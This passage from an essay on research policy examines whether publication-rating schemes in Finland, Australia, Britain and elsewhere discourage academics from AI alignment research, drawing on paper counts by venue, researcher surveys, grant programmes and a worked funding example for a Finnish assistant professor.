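MDPI, which published 187 of the 271 downgraded journals, objected in its *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025). It questioned how an objective process could downgrade so many at once when the Forum stresses that it evaluates each journal individually. MDPI has an interest in the outcome, but it had identified a change of policy. Times Higher Education's *Finland downgrades MDPI and Frontiers* reports that the Forum had previously said it evaluated each journal independently, and now allowed panels to consider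 a publisher's operating model.

The exceptions show that the panels still made some distinctions between titles, and researchers could ask them to reconsider. In spring 2025, the panels moved 33 venues, including *Frontiers in Genetics*, from level 0 to level 1 after proposals from researchers (Publication Forum, *Results of Spring 2025 panel evaluations*). However, MDPI might reasonably dislike having its journals in the category below level 1, which also includes new local journals, professional magazines and predatory publishers (Publication Forum, 2025).

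A fall in Finnish articles in MDPI journals in 2025 could continue an earlier trend rather than reflect the downgrade. According to the Publication Forum, the number had already fallen from almost 2,800 in 2021 to 2,400 in 2022. The downgrade still seems useful for studying the effect of incentives, since it reduced the incentive sharply on a known date. The publishers involved also work fast, so any effect should appear sooner than at most journals.

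Universities were also changing their own policies. Aalto University ended its 10 per cent discount agreements with MDPI in October 2024 and with Frontiers at the start of 2025, so its authors faced higher prices at about the same time as the credit fell. The publicity may also have had an effect, because a researcher who read that MDPI's journals were in a "grey area" might avoid them without thinking about funding.

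An earlier case suggests that authors can react very quickly when a journal loses its standing. In March 2023 Web of Science removed MDPI's *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, which ended the journal's prospect of an impact factor. Its output immediately fell by 88 per cent, while output at MDPI's other journals fell by an average of 23 per cent that year. Those journals faced the same bad press, so the removal probably explains most of the difference. The removal affected authors around the world, whereas a Finnish rating matters only to Finns.

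### Finding a comparison group

National rules usually change for every academic at once, so researchers have to compare publishing before and after the change. But output also grows over time in most countries, collaboration increases, and governments tend to reform several things together, which makes the effect of any one rule hard to isolate. When Norway stopped paying for publications, for example, it also removed the payments for grants and doctorates. The problem is worse in machine learning, where conferences have grown so fast that almost any reform would appear to have increased the number of papers.

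Comparing countries helps, and the Chinese study uses India for this purpose, but a country's reasons for adopting an assessment scheme may also lead it to make other changes that affect publishing. For example, a government that thinks its researchers publish too little may increase their budgets and introduce a points system at the same time. If publications then rise, the national totals don't show which change was responsible.

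A better comparison is now possible in Norway, where research institutes and hospitals still receive money for publications but universities do not. All of them use the same register. If the payments affected how much researchers published, university output should fall relative to that of the institutes over the next few years. Many papers have authors in both sectors, so these would be best counted separately.

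Finland will provide a test closer to alignment. ICLR is due to rise to level 2 in January 2027, where NeurIPS and ICML will also be. If Finnish authors had been avoiding ICLR because of its rating, their share of its papers should increase from 2027 relative to their share at the other two conferences and to the choices of Swedish authors, whose incentives stay the same. The result could be unclear if Finnish groups publish too few papers at ICLR each year, or if they expect the ministry to drop publications from the formula in 2029.

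### Whether academics change subject

Most of these studies count papers without recording their topics, so they cannot show whether academics changed what they work on. Aagaard and colleagues were asked to examine risk-taking in research, which is closer to the question, but their English summary gives no finding on it. They warned that incentives might influence new generations of researchers more than established ones.

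There is better evidence that some subjects earn less credit than others. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2012), Ismael Rafols and colleagues compared British business schools with units in innovation studies, a field that draws on economics, sociology and engineering. The top journals in the Association of Business Schools' ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones. The ranking therefore favoured the business schools, though citations did not support that advantage.

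Research on AI governance has a similar mixture of disciplines, and its main conferences do badly in ICORE, so academics in this area could face the same disadvantage. However, Rafols and colleagues measured credit and only suggested that researchers might become more conventional as a result.

New ideas also take longer to gain recognition. *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, examined research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. It classed a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1 per cent, but less likely to be there after only a few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. An assessment that relies on venue ratings or early citations will therefore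 undervalue some of the most important work. Again, this is evidence about how research is rewarded, not about whether academics change what they publish in response.

British economics is perhaps the best-known case in which assessment may have changed what a discipline studies. In *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (2013), Frederic Lee, Xuan Pham and Gyun Gu argued that the REF's predecessor pushed out heterodox economists, who reject the assumptions of mainstream theory, because departments preferred to hire people who could publish in a small group of mainstream journals. Lee was a prominent heterodox economist, so he was not a neutral observer. Heterodox economics has also been marginal in the United States, which has no national assessment, so the discipline's own preferences may explain much of what happened.

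The comparison with alignment is imperfect, because the leading machine-learning conferences publish alignment papers, while the leading economics journals published little heterodox work. But the argument is useful because it doesn't depend on any economist having changed subject. A field can also shrink when departments replace members who retire or leave with people who work on other subjects. Surveys of academics would miss this, since they don't reach people who were never hired. For alignment, better evidence would be records of which posts departments advertised, who applied, and whether candidates with mostly workshop papers and preprints were shortlisted.

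## Counts of where alignment papers appear and who writes them

Venue ratings disadvantage alignment research only if much of it appears in venues that earn little credit. Several groups have counted AI safety papers in recent years, and nearly all the conference papers they found were at highly rated conferences. But most of these groups searched mainly at such conferences, so they were unlikely to find many papers at lower-rated ones.

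### How each study defined the field

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses the broadest definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects", so work on robustness, bias, and explaining a model's decisions counts alongside alignment. Analysts labelled a sample of articles and built a classifier to imitate their judgements. The country shares in ETO's *AI safety* imply a total of about 56,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 3 per cent of AI research.

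Even this definition normally leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not qualify. Public policy articles are also less likely to count.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found far fewer papers because they concentrated on peer-reviewed work. They searched Web of Science and Scopus up to November 2023 for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works, which brought in some preprints, and then cut 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction, which is much closer to what alignment researchers study.

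The same two researchers later added papers, including preprints, from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, and their total rose to 1,780. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that no peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety and that the newest work often appeared as preprints and blog posts. If they kept all the earlier papers, the additions made up 78 per cent of the new collection. Not all of the increase was informal work, because some of the added papers had passed peer review and the new search covered another 20 months.

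Three other studies searched conference proceedings. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched papers from twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for any of 216 keywords from AI safety or AI ethics, then had a language model check each match. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords from both fields. They excluded arXiv partly because preprints lack peer review and often duplicate conference papers.

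*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a narrower definition, drawn from AI companies' safety policies and from research agendas. The definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model classified 2,182 main-track papers at ten conferences as safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* applied a similar definition to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

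| Study | Where it looked | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, first review | Two databases and some influential preprints, to November 2023 | 383 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, extended collection | The first review, plus 35 labs and researchers, to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2019–2026 (without NeurIPS 2026) | 2,328 |
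| Roytburg and Miller | Proceedings of twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that overlap with ethics |
| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

These totals cannot be combined to show what share of alignment papers appears in conferences, journals, workshops or preprints. Each group decided which kinds of publication to search before it started counting, and many papers must appear in several collections.

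### Similar totals, different papers

Roytburg and Miller classed 2.8 per cent of the papers they searched as purely safety, and Silva and Oduro classed 3.1 per cent of theirs as safety. These shares are similar, but the two studies were largely counting different papers. Silva and Oduro matched the two collections by title and found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. In their own first screening, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent of these as safety, with 31 per cent under reliability and explainability, 32 per cent under general machine learning, and the rest under ethics.

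Silva and Oduro's results are much closer to the LessWrong post's. In 2025, safety papers made up 6.4 per cent of accepted papers by Silva and Oduro's count and 6.1 per cent by the post's. But both counts used versions of the same language model, DeepSeek V4, and similar categories, so each only weakly confirms the other.

Alignment in the strict sense is a minority of what these two studies call safety. The clearest alignment categories are:

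- alignment training;
- scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors;
- scheming and deception;
- agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems;
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

Together these categories contain 565 of Silva and Oduro's papers (26 per cent) and 687 of the post's (30 per cent). Many alignment researchers would also include interpretability, which would roughly double both shares, to about 60 per cent.

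### How many papers are in highly rated venues

Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, 97 per cent appeared at seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, all of which ICORE grades A* or A. The other 63 papers appeared at three conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, including AIES and FAccT, which ICORE grades poorly. By this count, an Australian department that relied on ICORE would give almost all safety papers a high grade.

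Finland's ratings divide the same conferences more sharply. The LessWrong post found 744 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025 and reported that safety had a similar share at each conference. Silva and Oduro list how many papers each one accepted. If the shares were exactly equal, the 744 papers would divide as follows:

| Conference | Accepted papers, 2025 | Estimated safety papers | Finnish level in 2025 | ICORE2026 grade |
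|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5,286 | 319 | 3 | A* |
| ICML | 3,330 | 201 | 3 | A* |
| ICLR | 3,703 | 224 | 1 | A* |

About 70 per cent of the safety papers would be at Finland's highest level and 30 per cent at its lowest ordinary level. With open access, they would earn a Finnish university an average of 3.7 points each, compared with 4.8 if ICLR had been at level 3. If the proposed ratings for 2027 take effect, all three conferences will be at level 2.

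Even in 2025, ICLR's low rating disadvantaged safety researchers no more than other machine-learning researchers, because safety papers made up a similar share of the papers at all three conferences.

The results would have been less favourable if the studies had included informal work. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many safety tests appear. The LessWrong post describes reports, blog posts and other work outside the conferences as a large part of safety research, but gives no number. If for each of Silva and Oduro's papers there were another that never got beyond a preprint or workshop, the share in venues graded A* or A would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. With three such papers for each one, it would be 24 per cent.

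The topics of the conference papers suggest that some work is missing. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Silva and Oduro found two papers on it in six years, and the post's count includes nine. For model organisms, the counts were three and five. Perhaps few people write about these subjects, or they mostly publish elsewhere. The classifiers gave each paper one main category, so some control papers may be counted under monitoring or safeguards.

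These counts don't show whether conferences reject alignment papers more often than others. Safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, which makes a general prejudice against it look unlikely, but safety submissions may have grown even faster. Someone could check this at ICLR by running the same classifier on all submissions, including rejected ones, and comparing acceptance rates by topic.

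### Universities, companies and non-profits

Universities and public institutes produce most AI safety research under ETO's broad definition. They account for eight of the ten organisations with the most articles, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588, and the other two are companies. The six American companies in ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles appear on at most 1,331 articles, about 11 per cent of the American total.

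Companies put more emphasis on safety than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent). The study's charts compare leading institutions such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Stanford and Berkeley, so the figures may not hold for an ordinary computer science department.

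For the narrower definition of safety, the best evidence is in the LessWrong post, which searched about 2,300 papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The post also tried to identify which organisation had led each paper. MATS, a non-profit programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most with 48, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46. These totals are rough because the post counted papers towards MATS even if the authors mentioned it only in their acknowledgements, and credited papers to Mila generously.

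About 1,700 of the 2,300 papers had no link to anyone on the list. Most of these probably came from ordinary university groups, although some must have come from companies not known for safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, even though the listed organisations were publishing far more by then. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside the specialist safety organisations.

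Where authors work matters for the argument about assessment, because a university lecturer has to satisfy a promotion committee and a researcher at an AI company does not. If assessment rules made conference safety work impractical for academics, the field would probably not have grown mainly outside the specialist organisations. But the counts do not show how much more academics would have written under different rules, or what they wrote and never submitted to a conference.

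Many authors also seem to contribute only once. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers in their collection were purely about safety, and only 1,233 of them (13 per cent) had more than one paper. The figure for ethics was 14 per cent. Some of the people with one paper were probably students, and others may have been academics who wrote it alongside their usual work. Publishing one paper at a good conference carries little career risk in any of the countries described earlier, but moving to alignment full-time could carry considerable risk.

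### Comparing countries

If strict venue ratings discouraged safety research, countries that use them should do less of it, relative to their size. ETO's figures allow a rough comparison of five countries whose assessment systems are described above. The last column shows each country's safety articles divided by ETO's count of all its AI articles.

| Country | Role of venue ratings | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI articles |
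|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No national ratings | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| United Kingdom | No official weight in the REF | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| Australia | No official grades since 2011; departments may use ICORE | 1,186 | At least 2.9% |
| Italy | Can inform peer review | 1,047 | 2.5% |
| China | Many departments apply the CCF list to individuals | 6,772 | 1.5% |

The counts include articles from companies and other employers, but most probably came from universities and public institutes. Australia is not on ETO's list of the ten largest producers of AI articles, so it must have published fewer than France, which is tenth with 40,424. At least 2.9 per cent of Australia's AI articles were therefore about safety.

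The countries' growth rates suggest that venue ratings did not hold safety research back, although the ordering is roughly what one would expect if ratings had done so. Safety's share of AI research grew fastest in China, which has the strictest ratings. It more than doubled there between 2019 and 2024, as safety articles grew by 365 per cent and AI articles by 119 per cent. The share rose by about three fifths in Italy, half in the United Kingdom and a quarter in the United States. China may have been catching up from a low base, but its ratings evidently did not prevent this.

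Other differences between the countries could explain both patterns. American academics have more AI companies nearby and better access to philanthropic money for safety. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers in the LessWrong post's collection. China publishes a lot of applied AI research, including more than 1,800 articles from its state electricity company, which lowers its safety share regardless of how academics are assessed. Japan and India also have low shares, at 1.6 and 1.2 per cent. For the pattern in the table to hold more widely, India's ratings would have to be at least as strict as China's.

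ETO's definition makes the comparison a poor guide to alignment research. A country with many researchers in robust image recognition could rank highly without publishing anything on scheming or scalable oversight. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

Changes in ETO's data can have effects as large as the differences between countries. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found American authors on 30 per cent of safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The current figure, for 2019 to 2024, is 21 per cent. The two periods share five years, so a real fall could hardly explain the nine-point drop. More likely explanations are two changes that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports in the new edition: more accurate information about authors' employers and an expanded classification of research fields.

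The comparison also lacks Finland, Norway and Poland, where it would be most useful because their national ratings are much more explicit than Italy's. None of the three is among ETO's ten largest producers of safety research, so each must have published fewer safety articles in six years than tenth-placed Japan's 931. With output that small, one active research group could noticeably change a country's share.

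Starting with preprints would be more informative. Researchers could collect alignment preprints by university authors in Finland, Poland and the United States, follow each one for two years, and record whether it reached a main conference, a journal, a workshop or nowhere else. If ratings push academics towards formal publication, Finnish and Polish preprints should end up in rated venues more often than American ones on similar topics. The comparison would show how ratings affect people who already work on alignment, but would miss anyone the ratings had kept out of the field.

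## What academics say limits their work on alignment, and what pays for it

Publication records can't explain why some academics never start working on alignment and others give it up, and nobody seems to have surveyed academics directly on whether research assessment keeps them from the subject. The closest evidence is a 2026 survey about one type of safety research, two sets of interviews with other AI researchers, and some first-hand accounts. Many of these come from people who already work on AI safety, who can explain what slows them down but not what kept others out.

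### Time, money and careers

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 per cent of them academics, and interviewed 17. They asked what had held people back from research on human subjects, such as experiments on whether a chatbot can manipulate its users. Respondents rated twelve barriers from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

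| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers | Governance researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

The effect on careers had the lowest average of all twelve. Governance researchers worried slightly more about publication than technical researchers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. One might expect a difference because ICORE gives low grades to governance researchers' conferences.

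These ratings don't apply directly to the rest of alignment. One interviewee had to drop a human study that would have cost $300,000, while another said that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Money is probably a smaller obstacle for most alignment experiments than for human studies. Worries about publication are probably smaller too, since human studies take longer and are harder to publish at a machine-learning conference. Respondents gave these worries such low ratings even in this area, which is some evidence that assessment doesn't have a large effect.

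However, the answer "lack of time" could hide some of the effect. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, where a few months of work produce a good result. An academic who needs several papers a year may report a lack of time when the real constraint is the number of papers required. The survey also did not separate teaching from other demands on people's time.

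Bo and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, contacting attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. About nine in ten respondents lived in North America or Europe. The sample would not include a lecturer who wanted to work on alignment but chose computer vision because it seemed safer.

Stronger testimony about publishing pressure comes from a neighbouring field, AI for social impact, in which researchers build systems for charities, hospitals and similar partners. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews to describe academics who set such projects aside for work that is easier to publish. Early in their career, one participant presented field work as just an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

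This is similar to how assessment might lead alignment researchers to change what they study. But participants blamed the culture of computer science, in which researchers are expected to publish many papers at competitive venues, including in countries without national assessment. Alignment papers are also often easier to publish than field work with a charity, because researchers can run many of the experiments on a public model without waiting for a partner.

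Many AI researchers may prefer other subjects. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* covers conversations held in 2022 with 97 AI researchers, in which the interviewers asked whether people would like to work on alignment. According to *Analyze transcripts*, a companion page, 13 of the 55 who answered, or about a quarter, were potentially interested. The share may well be higher now that the subject is better known. Some of the other 42 may have been uninterested for career reasons, but a change in venue ratings would do little to attract anyone who found the subject unconvincing.

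### Whether to publish at conferences or on forums

People who work on alignment outside universities often don't need academic credit. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons they usually gave for not publishing at machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy with other things. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which quotes this list, adds complaints about speed from the heads of two non-profits. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing.

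None of these researchers mentioned research assessment, but they had no reason to, because nobody counts their employers' publication points. A Finnish or Polish lecturer who followed their example would lose credit that these researchers never needed.

Researchers also disagree about whether peer review improves alignment work. In the discussion of *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter doubted that conference papers were the best way to reach machine-learning researchers, since a blog post in plain technical language takes much less time and might be read as widely. Another replied that researchers can easily mistake their work for real progress when reviewers would quickly show that it was incomplete or repeated earlier research. This commenter also worried that people who never write a peer-reviewed paper don't learn how, and so can't move to academic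 venues later.

*The role of academia in AI safety*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for peer review. It argues that writing a paper forces authors to offer a concrete solution to a concrete problem, and that alignment needs the close feedback that follows. On this view, a rule that leads academics to publish at NeurIPS instead of on a forum may help the field, even if it takes them a few months longer.

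Complaints from researchers in natural language processing support the second commenter. According to Transformer, some of them say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. These researchers belong to an established field that competes with the newcomers for attention, so they may be exaggerating, but a good reviewer would catch duplicated work.

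The main conferences accept work that has already appeared online, so an academic can publish a post and then submit it as a paper. For an academic whose doctoral student needs the paper anyway, turning the post into a paper may add almost no work.

Credit does not appear to be a major obstacle for some academics. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who was about to become a professor at Boston University, called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said academia was "not hurting for students". Krueger said most academics had considered alignment very fringe until quite recently. Accounts of career risk from even five years ago may therefore describe a prejudice that has since faded.

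Both had got faculty posts, though, and Saphra's subject fits easily into existing conferences. A doctoral student who wants to write a purely theoretical thesis about how a superintelligent system might behave will probably find it harder to publish enough to get such a post.

### Who gets alignment grants

The largest recent programme aimed specifically at alignment is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with contributions from other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The funders invited 101 full proposals and awarded £27 million to 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. At most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded.

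The programme makes little use of the distinctions that publication formulas depend on. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the selection criteria as relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. Applicants listed relevant publications, preferably with links, and did not need to show that these had appeared at rated venues. Funders accept code, simulations and prototypes as results, as well as papers. An academic could therefore win a grant with a good record of preprints and complete it by producing software, though neither would earn a Finnish university any points.

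Reviewers could still view a candidate with NeurIPS papers more favorably when they judge a team's capacity, since the criteria do not rule this out.

The money covers salaries, travel, computing and some overheads. It can pay for an academic's own time, although a head of department would still have to agree to reduce that person's teaching. The funders recommended 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for projects in the programme as a whole. One prospective applicant complained that projects were expected to start two weeks after the funding decision, which left no time to recruit. An academic with an existing team would find it much easier to start on time than a new lecturer without one.

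Academics can't rely on another round of Alignment Project funding soon. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's page for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, later said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

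Several other programmes are smaller or have stricter conditions:

- The Challenge Fund, which the institute launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits in any country, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* explains.
- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. It supports safety research on models whose weights are public, but credits can't pay anyone's salary.
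- The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered money, computing power and offices in San Francisco and Berlin, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. It gave priority to people who would work there in person, which would be difficult for a lecturer with classes in another city.

Private philanthropy is also important. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the effects of transformative AI. Transformer also reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. If so, an American academic who wants to specialise in alignment may depend on a few donors, and a change in one donor's priorities could matter more than any venue rating.

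### Computing power, salaries and supervisors

A university can't train a leading AI model. According to Transformer, training one in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Krueger said many researchers felt they had to join a company to work on the best models. Transformer adds that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics.

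Plenty of alignment research needs far less computing power. An academic can prove a theorem about learning algorithms without any, or test a company's model through its public interface for the price of the queries. At the estimated cost of under $1,000 for a computational paper, most departments can probably afford small experiments. A lack of computing power therefore mainly narrows the range of alignment questions an academic can study.

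Salaries are a more general problem. Transformer also reports that the average stipend of an American doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. This compares students with experienced employees, and the gap for professors must be smaller. Still, someone who leaves a doctorate for such a job gives up the intellectual freedom of a university for several times the income, and no plausible change in publication rules would make up the difference.

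Academics who leave for a company to escape the pressure to publish may find it hard to publish at all, because companies impose their own limits. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

Supervisors affect what students research more directly than any of these factors. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve human-level AI. The student planned to fit in topics they thought important "while on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". Another student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. A third wanted to be accepted as a theoretical researcher and feared that colleagues would dismiss any human studies she did as "woman" research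 because she was a woman.

A supportive supervisor may also lack the relevant knowledge. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. This is one person's impression, from a debate about whether academics or specialist organisations contribute more. Money can solve this problem only slowly, because supervisors take years to train.

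Non-profit programmes have partly filled the gap. Applications to MATS, a mentoring programme, have grown about twentyfold over three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard. Many people evidently want supervision in alignment research and cannot get it from their own departments.

### One Finnish assistant professor

Suppose an assistant professor at a Finnish university can write either one NeurIPS paper or four papers for non-archival workshops in 2026, all on alignment. Both options take the same amount of work, and all the papers would be openly available. At the 2025 value of a publication point, the NeurIPS paper would bring the university about €18,000 over three years, and the workshop papers would bring it nothing.

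Four archival workshop papers at level 1 earn 1.2 points each, for a total of 4.8, the same as the NeurIPS paper. If the formula kept its present weights after level 3 ends in 2027, the NeurIPS paper would earn 3.6 points and the four workshop papers would still earn 4.8. The formula therefore does not generally favor conferences over workshops that publish proceedings.

The university would gain far more from a grant. A typical grant, the Research Council of Finland's Academy Project, pays a single research group up to €600,000 over four years, according to the grants database Granted AI. An early-career researcher could instead apply for an Academy Research Fellowship, which averaged about €677,000 in the natural sciences and engineering, according to the council's *RCF selects new Academy Research Fellows and Academy Projects* (2026). About 14 per cent of applications to the two schemes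 succeeded.

| Result | Approximate income for the university |
|---|---|
| One NeurIPS paper | €18,000 |
| Four non-archival workshop papers | Nothing |
| Four archival workshop papers at level 1 | €18,000 |
| One Academy Project at the maximum | €600,000 |
| One application for that project, with a 14 per cent chance | €84,000 on average |

A full grant is worth about 33 NeurIPS papers, and just applying for one is worth nearly five. At the maximum rate of €150,000 a year, a NeurIPS paper would be worth about six weeks of the project's funding.

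The grant also earns core funding, because Finland's formula allocates as much for competitive research grants as for publications, about €275 million a year each. A €600,000 grant would almost certainly earn more core funding than one NeurIPS paper. It would earn less only if the formula paid under 3 cents for each euro of grant income. For that to happen, Finnish universities would have to win more than €9 billion in grants a year, over four times their entire core funding, or the formula would have to value this grant far below others.

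A university can spend core funding as it likes, but it has to spend a grant on the project. Grants can also create costs. The Finnish Union of University Professors' *Objectives for the Government Programme 2027–2031* notes that international projects need core funding too, for example to match the outside funder's contribution. The union has an interest in arguing for more core funding, but a department that runs short of it may still struggle to accept the grants it wins.

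For the assistant professor, however, the grant is more clearly useful. It can pay for a doctoral student to work on alignment, and a fellowship can pay the professor's own salary, whereas the university does not have to pass on any of the publication money.

This comparison leaves out the grants that papers help to win. If one NeurIPS paper raised the chance of winning a €600,000 grant by three percentage points, it would add another €18,000 in expected income and double its value to the university. Such an effect is plausible because small differences between excellent applicants may decide who gets funded. According to the Research Council of Finland, only about a quarter of Academy Project applications that received one of the two highest ratings got funding. But the reviewers read a research plan as well as a publication list, and the Publication Forum's rules forbid them to use its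 levels. Any benefit should therefore come from the paper's quality and NeurIPS's reputation rather than its Publication Forum level.

In Britain, a four-star paper is worth £65,000 to £100,000 over eight years by the earlier estimate, so the average Alignment Project grant is worth as much as five to seven such papers. A British head of department has more financial reason than a Finnish one to care about an individual paper, if it is among the few that the department submits.

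### Doctoral students, fixed-term researchers and professors

Doctoral students rarely have to think about a national assessment formula. They need a supervisor who will accept the topic, enough results for a thesis, and a publication record that will impress their next employer. A workshop paper or a widely read preprint may be enough for an AI company or a safety non-profit, but students applying to universities will want at least a few main-conference papers.

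Students also have little control over funding. The Alignment Project requires its lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that universities do not typically employ their doctoral students. Most students can therefore join a project but not lead one, though some could qualify in countries where doctoral researchers are employees.

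Bo and colleagues concluded from their interviews that mentors, institutions and professional incentives constrain junior researchers most. Seven of their 17 interviewees were students, so the evidence is fairly direct, but they did not compare survey ratings of barriers by career stage.

Fixed-term researchers probably face the greatest risk from assessment because they have to apply for a new post every few years. The post is often in another country, where the hiring committee may use a ranking the applicant has never considered. Someone who spent a two-year contract in Norway on a safety benchmark and some non-archival workshop papers would have no publication points to show a committee that asked for them. Unlike a professor, they could not wait for the work to gain recognition, because their contract would end first.

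Grants don't easily solve this. Researchers can lead an Alignment Project grant only if their contract lasts until the project ends or their university extends it. If the grant holder moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. The REF's employment link also prevents most of the researcher's old papers from counting for a new British employer. A two-year project can therefore tie a researcher to a university that hasn't promised them a job afterwards.

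An assistant professor on probation is usually in a stronger position, because they have several years to produce good papers and have students to help write them. The danger is one long project that fails. They could reasonably spend most of their time on alignment topics that fit NeurIPS or ICML, and post riskier ideas as preprints. An assistant professor in AI governance has fewer safe choices because the field's own conferences are graded low.

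In most countries, a full professor can safely ignore ratings, apart from any effect on salary or teaching hours. But professors need money to hire people, and those people need publication records that will get them jobs. A professor who would happily publish on a forum may submit to NeurIPS for a student's sake. National rules can therefore influence a research group even when its leader has nothing to gain from them.

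### How much assessment could matter

Those who think assessment matters could argue that most of its effect is not captured by its direct financial value. A publication record helps determine who gets interviewed, who wins grants and, in some places, how much a person teaches. Spain's old rules cut teaching by a third for academics with a strong enough record of passing research evaluations. That reduction is worth much more to an alignment researcher than €18,000 paid to the university.

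Assessment rules may also change what researchers study without making anyone leave the field. The Finnish Union of University Researchers and Teachers' *Higher education funding models should be developed to support the core tasks* argues that the Publication Forum's ratings steer researchers towards highly rated international publications and marginalise smaller fields. In alignment, similar pressure could favour experiments that fit a nine-page conference paper over safety benchmarks, failed replications and research on governance.

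One argument that national assessment rules have only a minor effect on alignment work is that technical alignment papers at the main machine-learning conferences earn as much credit as papers on other subjects. American universities have no national assessment, but their tenure committees also expect strong conference papers, so abolishing the rules in other countries would probably leave much of the pressure to publish at conferences.

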